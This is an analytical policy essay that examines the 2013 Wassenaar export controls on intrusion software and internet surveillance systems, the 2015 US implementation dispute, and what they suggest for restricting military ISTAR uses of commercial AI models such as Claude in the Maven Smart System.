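# Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a precedent for restricting military uses of commercial AI models

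## Export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement and military uses of AI models

An export control is a legal rule that requires a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain things abroad. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which are goods, programs and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Since 1996 a group of states, now 42, has agreed on common lists of such items through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 these states added two kinds of surveillance product to their dual-use list: systems for monitoring internet traffic, and items related to intrusion software, meaning software made to get past a device's protections and extract data or change how a program runs. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, calls this the first international effort to regulate commercial spyware directly.

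Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their makers now supply armed forces as well as civilian customers, and some of the military work consists of finding and identifying targets. Like spyware, a foundation model is a commercial product made of code, and it can be copied across a border without going through customs. Anyone who wants to restrict its military uses has reason to study the 2013 Wassenaar control on intrusion software, both for guidance and for warnings, since the control ran into trouble almost at once.

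### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the sequence that BIS sets out, an exporter first checks whether the EAR apply to its item, then classifies the item by looking for a matching description on the US control list. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

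The company next checks the destination against a country chart, which shows where each reason for control requires a licence. It must also screen the recipient against government lists and consider what the recipient will do with the item. If the export requires a licence and no standing exception covers it, the company applies for a licence.

Under BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the regulations on deciding license applications, officials consider the item, its stated end use, the reliability of every party and any intelligence they hold. Within nine days they must act on the application themselves or refer it to other departments, typically Defense, Energy or State. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial with legal reasons. If it doesn't respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disagreements can go through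 three committees and then to the president. The whole process must take no more than 90 days, not counting some steps, such as checks on the recipient abroad. Before refusing a license, BIS must send the applicant its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond.

A licence covers only the item, end use and parties in the application, so BIS may license a product for one buyer and not for another. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants a licence, and a false statement makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke a licence without notice. This arrangement suits a buyer with one settled purpose better than the buyer of a general-purpose model, who may have dozens of purposes and can add more without buying anything new.

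### Lists, end uses and intangible items

The procedure above mixes two kinds of control. A list-based control applies to items that match a technical description. An end-use control, or catch-all, applies because of who will use an item or for what purpose, even if the item is not on a list. According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, an EAR99 item can still need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, a user of concern or a prohibited end use. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the usual catch-alls as covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, plus military end uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Much military intelligence work falls outside these catch-alls.

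Control lists make it clear to exporters which items are covered, but they also catch harmless sales. Catch-all controls apply to sales for a harmful use, so their effectiveness depends on how much the exporter knows about the customer.

Export law also distinguishes goods from software and from "technology", which here means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, in the form of technical data or technical assistance. It controls software if a list entry describes it, or if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a controlled item. It controls technology only to the extent that the technology is "required" for a controlled item to reach its listed performance or function. It is unsettled where a trained AI model belongs in this scheme. Brockmann notes that the Wassenaar examples of technical data include "models", listed between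 "diagrams" and "formulae", and concludes that the definition could conceivably cover fully trained AI models.

Many entries in these lists depend on the term "specially designed". BIS illustrates one limit of the term with a gasket that manufacturers use in both a tractor on the control list and an ordinary pick-up truck now in production. That gasket is not specially designed for the tractor. The regulations also contain a much wider test, "capable of", which comes from missile controls and requires only that an item be suitable for a purpose. Under that test, any memory circuit built to military specifications counts as capable of operating in a guidance system. A foundation model that can summarise any document is capable of summarising intercepted messages, though nobody designed it specially for that. The narrower "specially designed" test might well cover a version that its maker has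 retrained on military data for a targeting staff.

Export controls generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, as set out for technology in the General Technology Note published by Global Affairs Canada. Similar exemptions cover software that is generally available to the public. These exemptions bear directly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Controls are also harder to enforce on electronic transfers than on physical goods. SIPRI's Brockmann points out that authorities see little of such transfers and have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

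### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which 17 states coordinated export controls along East-West lines until they dissolved it in March 1994. According to its *About Us* page, the arrangement began with 33 members, including Russia, and nine more states have joined since. The members maintain two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, including tanks, warships and related software. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies covers areas including special materials, electronics, computers, information security and aerospace.

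All members meet in a plenary once a year, usually in December, and make decisions confidentially and by consensus. One state can therefore block a new entry or a correction to an old one. The decisions are politically rather than legally binding, as SIPRI notes of export control regimes in general. Each state has to write the lists into its own law, and the dates they take effect vary from state to state, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, last amended by the plenary of December 2025.

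Licensing is national as well. The founding text (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996) gives each state "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to allow or deny any transfer. Members report to one another every six months on arms transfers, and on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items, to destinations outside the group. They do not vote on each other's licences, so two members can reach opposite decisions about the same customer under the same entry without breaking a rule. The founding text also promises, in a passage quoted by the WTO, that the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". That promise is harder to keep for products that civilians buy in bulk than for warship parts.

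Korzak stresses that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers only the transfer of items, not their development, production, possession or use. For AI, this is its most important limit. The arrangement does not address a member state that builds spyware for its own police or uses a program it already owns against new targets. Its membership is also limited. Russia, India and the United States belong, but Israel and China, both important exporters of technology, do not.

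### Foundation models in ISTAR work

ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the military work of finding, watching and identifying targets. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes it as a class of applications that keep military decision-makers informed of what is happening on land, at sea, in the air, in space and across computer networks. One of its examples is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft used for both surveillance and attack. Software is used wherever people have to turn sensor data into information a commander can act on.

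The best-documented military use of a commercial foundation model is that of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, in the US military's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage by computer vision. Google worked on it until 2018, when employee protests led the company to withdraw, and the data company Palantir took over. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one view of the battlefield, and proposes which unit might strike a target and with what weapon. Claude was added in late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

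On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that defence and intelligence agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The war on Iran began two days later, so his statement confirms intelligence work in general but not use in the war. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, linked the company's products to the Iran campaign when he spoke of replacing those then in use in operations there (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

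The evidence for Claude's part in choosing targets comes from press reports. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post, as relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates. This account leaves open which component did the ranking. Klare also credits the combined system with drawing up and ranking target lists.

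Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. Maven's tools for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and on this account Claude does not recommend targets directly. It helps the other modules work together and makes them simpler for the operator to use. The disagreement matters for export control because, if Claude ranks targets, regulators can at least try to describe that function in a list entry. If it is an interface, it does roughly the same job in a targeting cell as in an insurance office, and a technical description of the model would hardly distinguish the two uses.

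End-use controls rely on the exporter's knowledge of the customer, but even an American company may not know how its own government has used its product. A US missile strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and Klare considers it unclear whether AI played any role. In June Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

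Claude was reportedly also used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service (2026) mentions this only as a report and adds that the Pentagon has not published the full range of uses for such models. There is firmer evidence that the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over contract limits. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said this work had been finished "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than either (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). When a military can replace a model within months, withholding one company's product achieves little while comparable ones are on sale.

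In all of these cases, American forces used American models, and export licensing was not what limited their access. The cases are evidence of what a foreign military might want from such a model, but only indirect evidence of what export controls could deny it. Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli targeting systems often cited in this debate, are weaker evidence still because, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, neither is a foundation model. Their use in Gaza shows how AI targeting can go wrong, but a licence requirement for general-purpose commercial models would not have covered them.

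### What a control could attach to

A licence requirement could apply to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with its architecture, make up the working model. It could apply to capabilities, so that a model needs a licence once it performs a specified task well enough, or to access from abroad, over the internet, to a model that stays on its provider's servers. The United States tried something like this last option in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models. The 2013 control on intrusion software had a technical description, exemptions, case-by-case licences and a list shared by many states. The question is which of these would still work for weights, capabilities or access, and which depended on features of spyware that AI models lack.

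Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that restricting weights would do much to limit ISTAR uses of AI models. They argue that outsiders can extract training data and model parameters through ordinary queries, or train their own model on another model's answers, and that the commercial models on which military versions are built are already publicly available. They would instead remove personal information from training sets and keep military systems separate from commercial models. Their objection is serious, but its strength depends on how good the copies are. A partial copy may be good enough to sort documents but much worse than the original at harder analysis.

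## What the 2013 entries controlled

In the years after the 2011 Arab uprisings, disclosures linked European surveillance companies to governments that persecuted their critics. The French company Amesys had supplied an internet-monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and the Italian company Area had contracted to supply one to Syria. Other firms sold programs that take over one person's computer or phone. Britain's Gamma International made the FinFisher family of these programs, and Italy's Hacking Team made a competitor, Remote Control System (RCS). Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that Ethiopia's government used European products to spy on people living in the United States and Britain.

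A licence requirement might not have stopped the early sales, because a licensing officer would have judged the customer as it looked at the time. Anderson points out in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a report for the digital rights group Access, that FinFisher, Area and Amesys made their deals when relations with Egypt, Syria and Libya were good and improving.

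Britain proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement control "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)" (quoted in Omanovic, 2013, *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*). France proposed an entry for "IP network surveillance systems", according to Silicon UK's *Privacy Pros Delight At International Surveillance Malware Pact*. The plenary of 3–4 December 2013 accepted both. People who spoke to the trade newsletter WTTLonline (2013) attributed the internet surveillance entry to European members who had learned what European firms sold to Gaddafi. They denied that Edward Snowden's disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance, which had begun that summer, had prompted it.

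Human rights were a large part of the motive for the 2013 entries, though the plenary justified them on grounds of "international and regional security and stability". Officials later gave military reasons as well. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides by national export officials, a French official writes that mapping people's relationships from their internet traffic can serve repression and also enhance a government's military capabilities. So at least one government behind the entries regarded this kind of analysis as close to ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance).

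### The definition of intrusion software

The 2013 list defines intrusion software by two conditions. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data on the device, or modify a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

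In the technical notes, "monitoring tools" include antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. "Protective countermeasures" are techniques for running code safely. Examples include address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts are kept in memory so that an attacker can't predict their locations, and sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed area of the system.

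Each condition offers a choice, so software can meet the definition in several ways. A police spyware program meets it by hiding from antivirus software and copying messages. An exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it misbehave, can meet it without hiding or stealing anything, by getting past a memory protection and running an instruction from outside. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College commenting on the US proposal to adopt the entries, gave the example of how researchers usually prove that a flaw in a Windows program is real, which is to make the program open the Windows calculator. No data leaves the machine, but the demonstration qualifies because opening the calculator is not part of the program's standard execution path.

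The definition has three groups of exclusions:

- hypervisors (programs that run virtual computers), debuggers and reverse-engineering tools;
- digital rights management software, which limits the copying of films, games and the like;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their property.

Some of these products resemble spyware. A program that reports a stolen laptop's location, for instance, does much the same thing as spyware that tracks a journalist.

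Most entries in the computer category are easier to apply because they depend on a number. The same plenary raised the threshold for digital computers from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013). States can keep raising this threshold as ordinary computers get faster. They had no comparable number for stealth, so the intrusion entries describe what software does, and exporters and officials have to decide whether a product fits the description.

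### Controlling the tools around the spyware

The plenary did not put intrusion software itself under control. The entries cover things that have a specified relationship to it:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified for the same four purposes.
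- 4.E.1.c covers technology for developing intrusion software.

As is usual on the list, supporting entries cover software for developing or producing the items in 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, and technology for developing, producing or using them.

The FinFisher and Hacking Team catalogues, which transparency activists published in 2014, show what the four verbs meant in practice. Anderson matched the products to the entries. Operators use FinSpy Agent or RCS Console to configure the spyware, list infected devices and read what they have sent back. FinFly ISP, an appliance installed at an internet provider, inserts the spyware into files while customers download them. FinSpy Master and RCS Server collect the stolen data. All of these products need a licence. FinSpy, the program that runs on the victim's phone or computer, does not, although the vendor charged at least €1,170 for each device targeted.

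The drafters left out the spyware itself for practical reasons. A British official's slides explain that every instance of intrusion software is different and that, if the software were controlled, any infected computer could be an export violation. A traveller who unknowingly carried an infected laptop abroad would have exported a controlled item. *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, by the campaign group Privacy International, gives another reason, which the group heard from people involved in the drafting. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send one another samples of malicious software, and controlling the samples would have slowed this exchange.

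This indirect approach also put the burden on the companies the drafters had in mind. Negotiators told the legal forum Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in large commercial systems such as FinFisher, which take a lot of labour and supporting software to build. The forum's contributors accepted this as the intent but doubted that the wording achieved it. They asked whether a security auditor's rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, can be separated from the code that installs it. They also asked when a line of code is specially designed to install intrusion software rather than software in general.

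Another difficulty is that a tool's status depends on what it works with. The definition of intrusion software includes harmless demonstration exploits as well as police spyware, so 4.D.4 covers tools for generating or delivering harmless exploits. The drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, which protected people who share samples of it but not people who build tools to handle those samples.

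4.E.1.c has a different problem because it applies to knowledge about intrusion software itself. An analyst could send a colleague abroad a working exploit without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it. The neighbouring entry, 4.E.1.a, refers to the General Technology Note and so covers only technology "required" for a controlled item. 4.E.1.c doesn't refer to the note, and intrusion software is not a controlled item. The American draft in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) added "required" to 4.E.1.c. Under the Wassenaar wording, an official could plausibly read the entry as covering any specific information that helps someone develop an exploit.

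Anderson thought the technology entry could usefully be applied to the services that come with government spyware. For a FinFly ISP installation in Oman in 2010, for example, a partner firm agreed to provide 45 days of work, including network analysis, installation and training. Anderson recommended that officials concentrate on this kind of consulting and leave research alone. Anderson also concluded that user training and after-sales support fell outside 4.E.1.c, which covers only development. That may be right, but 4.E.1.a covers technology for the use of controlled software, and "technology" includes training, so some of this support probably needed a licence anyway.

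### The internet surveillance entry

Entry 5.A.1.j, for internet surveillance systems, works quite differently. It covers a system only if the system does all of the following on a "carrier class" network, such as a national backbone:

1. analyses traffic at the application layer, meaning the content of emails, calls and web sessions as opposed to just their addresses;
2. extracts selected content and metadata;
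3. indexes what it has extracted.

The system must also be specially designed for two further functions:

4. searching by "hard selectors", which are data about an individual such as a name, email address or phone number;
5. mapping the relationships of a person or a group.

The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network's service.

Anderson identifies the fifth function, working out who knows whom, as the main constraint. Many products inspect internet traffic, and many can pick out one suspect's messages for the police, but far fewer map relationships. Anderson's list of covered products includes Amesys's EAGLE and Vastech's ZEBRA, both marketed for intelligence work. It leaves out equipment by Blue Coat, Sandvine and Utimaco because that equipment doesn't map relationships, even though activists had criticised Blue Coat after its devices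 were found in Syria.

5.A.1.j drew little protest because few products fitted it. A large maker of network equipment could sell almost its entire catalogue without a licence. The companies that did need one sold mostly to governments and telecommunications operators and had little reason to defend their trade in public. The entry also did not affect independent researchers, who might write exploits but had no reason to build a national monitoring centre. Its wording does not refer to legality, although the French official's slides describe it as controlling only unlawful interception. A company supplying such a product to a police force with a court order would therefore still need a licence.

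The same feature makes the entry easy to avoid. Area's system for Syria combined traffic probes from the French company Qosmos, storage software from Utimaco and Area's own analysis program, MCR Studio. The probes and storage software probably fall outside the entry. MCR Studio is the component most likely to be covered, because it was advertised as finding "both direct and indirect relationships among subjects". Anderson doubts that the entry would cover the installation if the supplier left MCR Studio out. The customer could then map relationships with another program. Utimaco suggested in its brochure that customers export the data to Analyst's Notebook, a general analysis program sold by IBM.

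US law partly closes this gap. BIS noted in 2015 that a company may not sell equipment separately if it knows the equipment will be combined with other items into a system covered by 5.A.1.j. But this, like any end-use control, depends on what the exporter knows. The phrase "carrier class" leaves another gap. Syria had pooled Blue Coat devices built for smaller networks to handle much larger ones, so Anderson urged officials to interpret the phrase by capacity and use as well as by position on the backbone.

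A foundation model could now replace Analyst's Notebook in such a system. It could list someone's associates from a store of extracted messages.

### Four items under the 2013 text

An exporter classifying a product or information under the intrusion entries has to identify the intrusion software involved, determine whether the item has one of the listed relationships to that software, and then check for an exemption.

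FinSpy Master is a control server for government spyware. The spyware is designed to avoid antivirus programs, and FinFisher tested which antivirus products could detect it. It also extracts data, so it meets both parts of the definition of intrusion software. None of the exclusions applies, since the spyware is not a way for owners to track their own property. The server counts as specially designed because its only purpose is to communicate with the spyware. It falls under 4.D.4 if sold as software and under 4.A.5 if sold as a hardware system.

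The General Software Note exempts software that is in the public domain, as well as software offered to the public from stock without restriction, if the user can install it without substantial further help. FinFisher sold only to governments, and its support contracts could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its server is therefore not exempt and needs a licence, as the drafters intended.

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A typical commercial tool for this work contains a library of exploits and launches them at the client's network. Many of the exploits defeat a protective countermeasure and run instructions supplied from outside, which makes them intrusion software. The tool generates and delivers them, so it falls under 4.D.4. The client's agreement doesn't change this, because neither the definition of intrusion software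 nor the entry mentions consent.

Whether a tool is exempt then depends on how the vendor sells it. The open-source version of Metasploit, a well-known framework for running exploits, is exempt. A proprietary tool is exempt if anyone can buy it and install it without much help. Anderson notes that some vendors sell only to security professionals to prevent misuse, and that they lose the exemption and need a licence as a result. But BlackShades, a $40 spying program that state-linked attackers had used against dissidents, was exempt because its makers sold it to anyone.

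Officials who spoke to Privacy International said they had never intended to control legitimate security research tools. However, BIS's 2015 proposal named penetration-testing products as covered, and the British slides of 2017 give penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item.

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, inspect its memory and change what it does next. The exclusions name debuggers, so a debugger is not intrusion software, but intrusion software itself needed no licence. An ordinary debugger falls outside 4.D.4 because programmers use it to find faults of every kind and nobody specially designed it to generate or deliver intrusion software. The exclusion mainly protects products that work with debuggers, which might otherwise count as communicating with intrusion software. Security researchers also write add-ons that turn a debugger into a tool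 for building exploits. The exclusion would not obviously protect these add-ons, because their purpose is to generate intrusion software.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product, writes an exploit and sends it to the company with several pages on how it works. The exploit may be intrusion software, but it needs no licence. If the pages explain how to make the exploit work reliably against modern protections, they are technical data for developing intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c covers them. The public-domain exemption doesn't apply because the researcher hasn't published them. The exemption for basic scientific research probably doesn't apply either, because the work has a specific practical aim.

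Anderson disagreed and listed private exploitation research among the things not covered, arguing that exploits are distinct from intrusion software. That reading fits the drafters' purpose better than their wording. Anderson acknowledges that a demonstration exploit may escape a sandbox and then run outside instructions, which nearly matches the definition of intrusion software. BIS read the entry more literally. In answers quoted by Bratus, it said that a researcher could send the exploit and a description of the flaw without a licence, but that accompanying information on developing the exploit might fall under the technology entry. Information was exempt if sent on the understanding that the recipient would make it public. The British slides, however, list bug bounty reports, which researchers send to companies for payment, as not controlled. The same report might therefore need a licence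 in the United States but not in Britain.

The exemption for planned publication offers little help to research that needs to stay secret. As Bratus explains, the owners of industrial control systems often can't repair a flaw quickly, so researchers and manufacturers may agree never to publish the details. A company that receives only the exploit may block that one attack without repairing the underlying flaw.

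### Defensive tools inside the entries

Bratus's comment lists several other defensive products that the entries cover. The most convincing example is the malware sandbox, a closed environment where analysts run a captured program and exchange messages with it to learn how it behaves. The sandbox's purpose is to communicate with intrusion software, so it fits the description in 4.D.4 well. Open-source sandboxes such as Cuckoo are exempt, but a proprietary one that its maker supplies with substantial support is not.

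Software that searches for flaws and automatically writes an exploit for each one also falls under the entry, because it generates intrusion software. Developers use such software to find out which flaws an attacker could use and which their protections already block. Bratus argued that a control on generating and delivering exploits would favour attackers, because defenders must protect whole networks and so depend more on automation. The argument assumes that licences would be slow or hard to get. The entries require licences but ban nothing, so much of the harm depends on how each state runs its licensing.

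Some of the examples are weaker. Bratus also counted tools that repair old software without its maker's help, and cited BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering the core of Windows. In Bratus's view, its installer would be controlled, but Anderson doesn't classify BlackICE as intrusion software. Under the definition, the answer depends on whether a program "defeats" a protection when the computer's owner has asked for the change.

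The definition can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal because it never mentions the owner's permission, which can't be found in the code. Bratus argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy* (2015) that export control has traditionally tried to judge a technology by its intrinsic properties, regardless of intent, and that this fails for software. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues had proposed a different wording in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014). As Motherboard summarised it, the control would apply to software that secretly steals sensitive information, rather than software that breaks into a computer. That would exempt sandboxes and most exploit generators. It would be less helpful for testers hired to see whether a company notices an intruder, since they may also copy files in secret.

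Anderson thought the entries were sound and preferred to keep the wording but interpret it narrowly. He wanted officials to consider a product's advertising, its customers, the vendor's business partners and whether the product had any legitimate use in security. This is sensible advice, but most of it concerns the sale rather than the code. Anderson concedes that FinFly and some advertising equipment differ little in function, and that FinFisher built one of its tools from an open-source security kit. If officials must know the customer to tell whether an item is on the list, the list-based control has become partly an end-use control, and exporters lose the certainty that a list is supposed to give them.

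The 2013 entries thus illustrate the drawbacks of two ways of drafting. 5.A.1.j describes a finished system and applies only when every listed function is present, so it doesn't cover ordinary products, but a seller can avoid it by leaving out one function. The intrusion entries describe a method that a spyware seller can't easily remove and still have a product, but defenders use the same method every day, so the entries cover their work too. Similarly, an entry that described a complete military targeting system, from sensor feeds to ranked coordinates, would probably miss the general-purpose model inside it, while one that described recognising objects in photographs would cover a great deal of civilian software.

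## How industry objections changed the rules, 2015 to 2022

By 2015 the European Union had written the 2013 entries into law, while American officials were still discussing how to do so. On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule and gave the public two months to comment. The law did not require BIS to consult on a rule of this kind, but it did so because, as it wrote in the draft, "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS".

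### The American draft

Under the draft, exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Almost the only exception was for exports to the US government or on its behalf. BIS also proposed removing the exemption for mass-market software, so a hacking tool that anyone could buy off the shelf and install would have needed a licence to leave the United States, even though the Wassenaar text required none. Published software, such as the open-source version of Metasploit, would have stayed outside the rules.

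BIS promised to look favourably on exports to American companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, to established business partners in friendly countries, and to a few allied governments, including Britain's and Australia's. It would decide other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations. The one exception was a "policy of presumptive denial" for products that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet repaired.

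Applicants had to describe what their product did, list any components from other suppliers, and explain how they had kept rootkit and zero-day functions out of it. BIS could also demand the source code of the controlled functions.

BIS seems to have expected a modest burden. Many of these products were already subject to encryption controls. They would lose the licence exception for encryption products, but BIS planned to compensate by issuing broad licences. It estimated that an application took 58 minutes to complete. Most of the draft's strictness was BIS's own choice, since the Wassenaar Arrangement lets each state decide how to grant and refuse licences.

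### What the objectors feared

BIS received 264 comments, according to a hearing notice in the Benton Institute's *Wassenaar*, though BIS later put the number at almost 300. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, said "virtually all" of them were negative, in testimony quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. The objectors included Google, Symantec, Cisco, FireEye, the industry group Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity, and independent researchers such as Sergey Bratus.

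Google, which pays outside researchers around the world to report flaws in its products, complained mainly that the draft could cover ordinary communication. Martin, an export lawyer, and Willis, a member of the Chrome security team, wrote on Google's security blog that this could include emails, code reviews, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and even some conversations in person. They expected Google to need thousands of licences, maybe tens of thousands.

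BIS interpreted its draft rule as requiring a licence for information on making an exploit work reliably against a computer's protections, but not for a description of a flaw. Bratus replied that software makers give low priority to flaws that their existing protections block. The information that would have required a licence was therefore often what would persuade a company to repair the flaw.

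Multinational companies had a related problem because BIS offered no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus the example of an American company that has Canvas, a commercial penetration-testing tool, and a foreign subsidiary that wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters can apply for a licence to send Canvas abroad and wait while attackers exploit the flaw. Alternatively, it can run the test from the United States, but that probably means loosening the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in, and it may need a licence anyway.

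McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told Congress on behalf of Symantec that penetration tests are hard to describe in advance. Testers often find something unexpected and need to test further, which the original licence might not cover. Some industries, such as electricity, have their own security standards that require penetration tests.

The draft also applied to deemed exports, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign. The group studied electricity-grid devices whose makers allowed access only under non-disclosure agreements, so it could not rely on the exemption for published information. Discussing the work with these students in their New Hampshire laboratory could therefore need a licence. Bratus also pointed to the paid courses that speakers give at security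 conferences. These go into more detail than the public talks, and the speakers usually don't publish the materials, so teaching a foreign student on such a course might count as a controlled export.

The presumption of denial drew some of the sharpest criticism. In its published answers to questions about the draft, BIS had said it presumed any product containing a rootkit or a zero-day exploit to be "offensive by design". Bratus objected that "rootkit" and "zero-day" are professional slang whose meaning depends on context, and that any new security technique is a zero-day to somebody. Symantec's Norton products insert themselves into the operating system and intercept data before the user sees it, as many rootkits do. BIS's presumption was wrong for much of the security industry, because penetration testers and antivirus companies look for unpatched flaws every day.

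Some objections overstated what the draft covered. McGuire testified that it covered virtually all security products, including antivirus software. BIS had explicitly said that it did not cover antivirus software, though Bratus fairly replied that most antivirus engines contain a sandbox for communicating with captured malware. McGuire also cited Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014. Symantec saw a surge of attacks within four hours, and McGuire argued that its engineers would have needed a licence before discussing such a flaw with foreign colleagues. But the flaw was already public, and export rules do not apply to published information, so only unpublished methods of exploiting it would have raised this problem.

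The predicted number of licences is also uncertain. Symantec had been filing fewer than a dozen applications a year and expected to need about 1,000 licences at first. Symantec and Google both wanted BIS to drop the draft, and neither company's estimate allowed for the broad licences that BIS had promised. However, BIS had no estimate of its own.

### Rights groups and other governments

Many of the rights groups that had campaigned for controls on spyware opposed the draft. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, writes that human rights and internet freedom groups united with industry against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, complained that BIS's published answers had made the scope of the controls more confusing. These groups had not necessarily given up on controlling spyware. Anderson, for example, in a report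 for Access, defended the Wassenaar wording and asked officials to leave research alone.

Governments that had already applied the entries did so in very different ways. McGuire testified that Japan worked with industry on exemptions for nearly every conceivable security product and kind of research. Israel, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but adopts its lists, tried in early 2016 to define intrusion software more rigorously. According to Hinck, it substantially reduced its licence requirements a few months later.

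The clearest case of harm to research comes from Japan. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, an annual contest there in which researchers break into phones. The company's head of threat research, Jewel Timpe, blamed the difficulty of getting licences quickly enough for the contest. McGuire reports no official refusal, but Hewlett-Packard's lawyers could not find a clear way to comply, even though Japan had generous exemptions.

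There is much less evidence of harm in Europe. McGuire's testimony surveys other countries but cites no European researcher whom the entries had stopped, although such a case would have strengthened its argument. Its European examples concern spyware companies that got round the controls or obtained generous licences. This could mean that the entries did little damage to research, or that European authorities rarely applied them to researchers. In the second case, Europe's experience is a poor guide to how the stricter American draft would have worked. McGuire added that some European officials now thought they had overreached, but did not name them.

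### Two rounds of renegotiation

BIS withdrew the draft in July 2015. According to McGuire, officials and companies met for months to rewrite it but failed. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the president's national security adviser to intervene.

At a congressional hearing on 12 January 2016, Ann Ganzer, the State Department official responsible for conventional arms threat reduction, said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016). Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security, who like Ganzer had no products to sell, also thought the control conflicted with American cybersecurity work, according to Hoffman's *New Multilateral Export Control Policy Conflicts with US Cyber Efforts* (2016).

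Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, announced the new American position in a letter around the start of March. According to the passage quoted by Maurer (2016), the United States had proposed to delete the control on technology for developing intrusion software and would go on discussing the controls on hardware and software tools. Hinck describes the position more broadly, as an attempt to remove the intrusion software controls.

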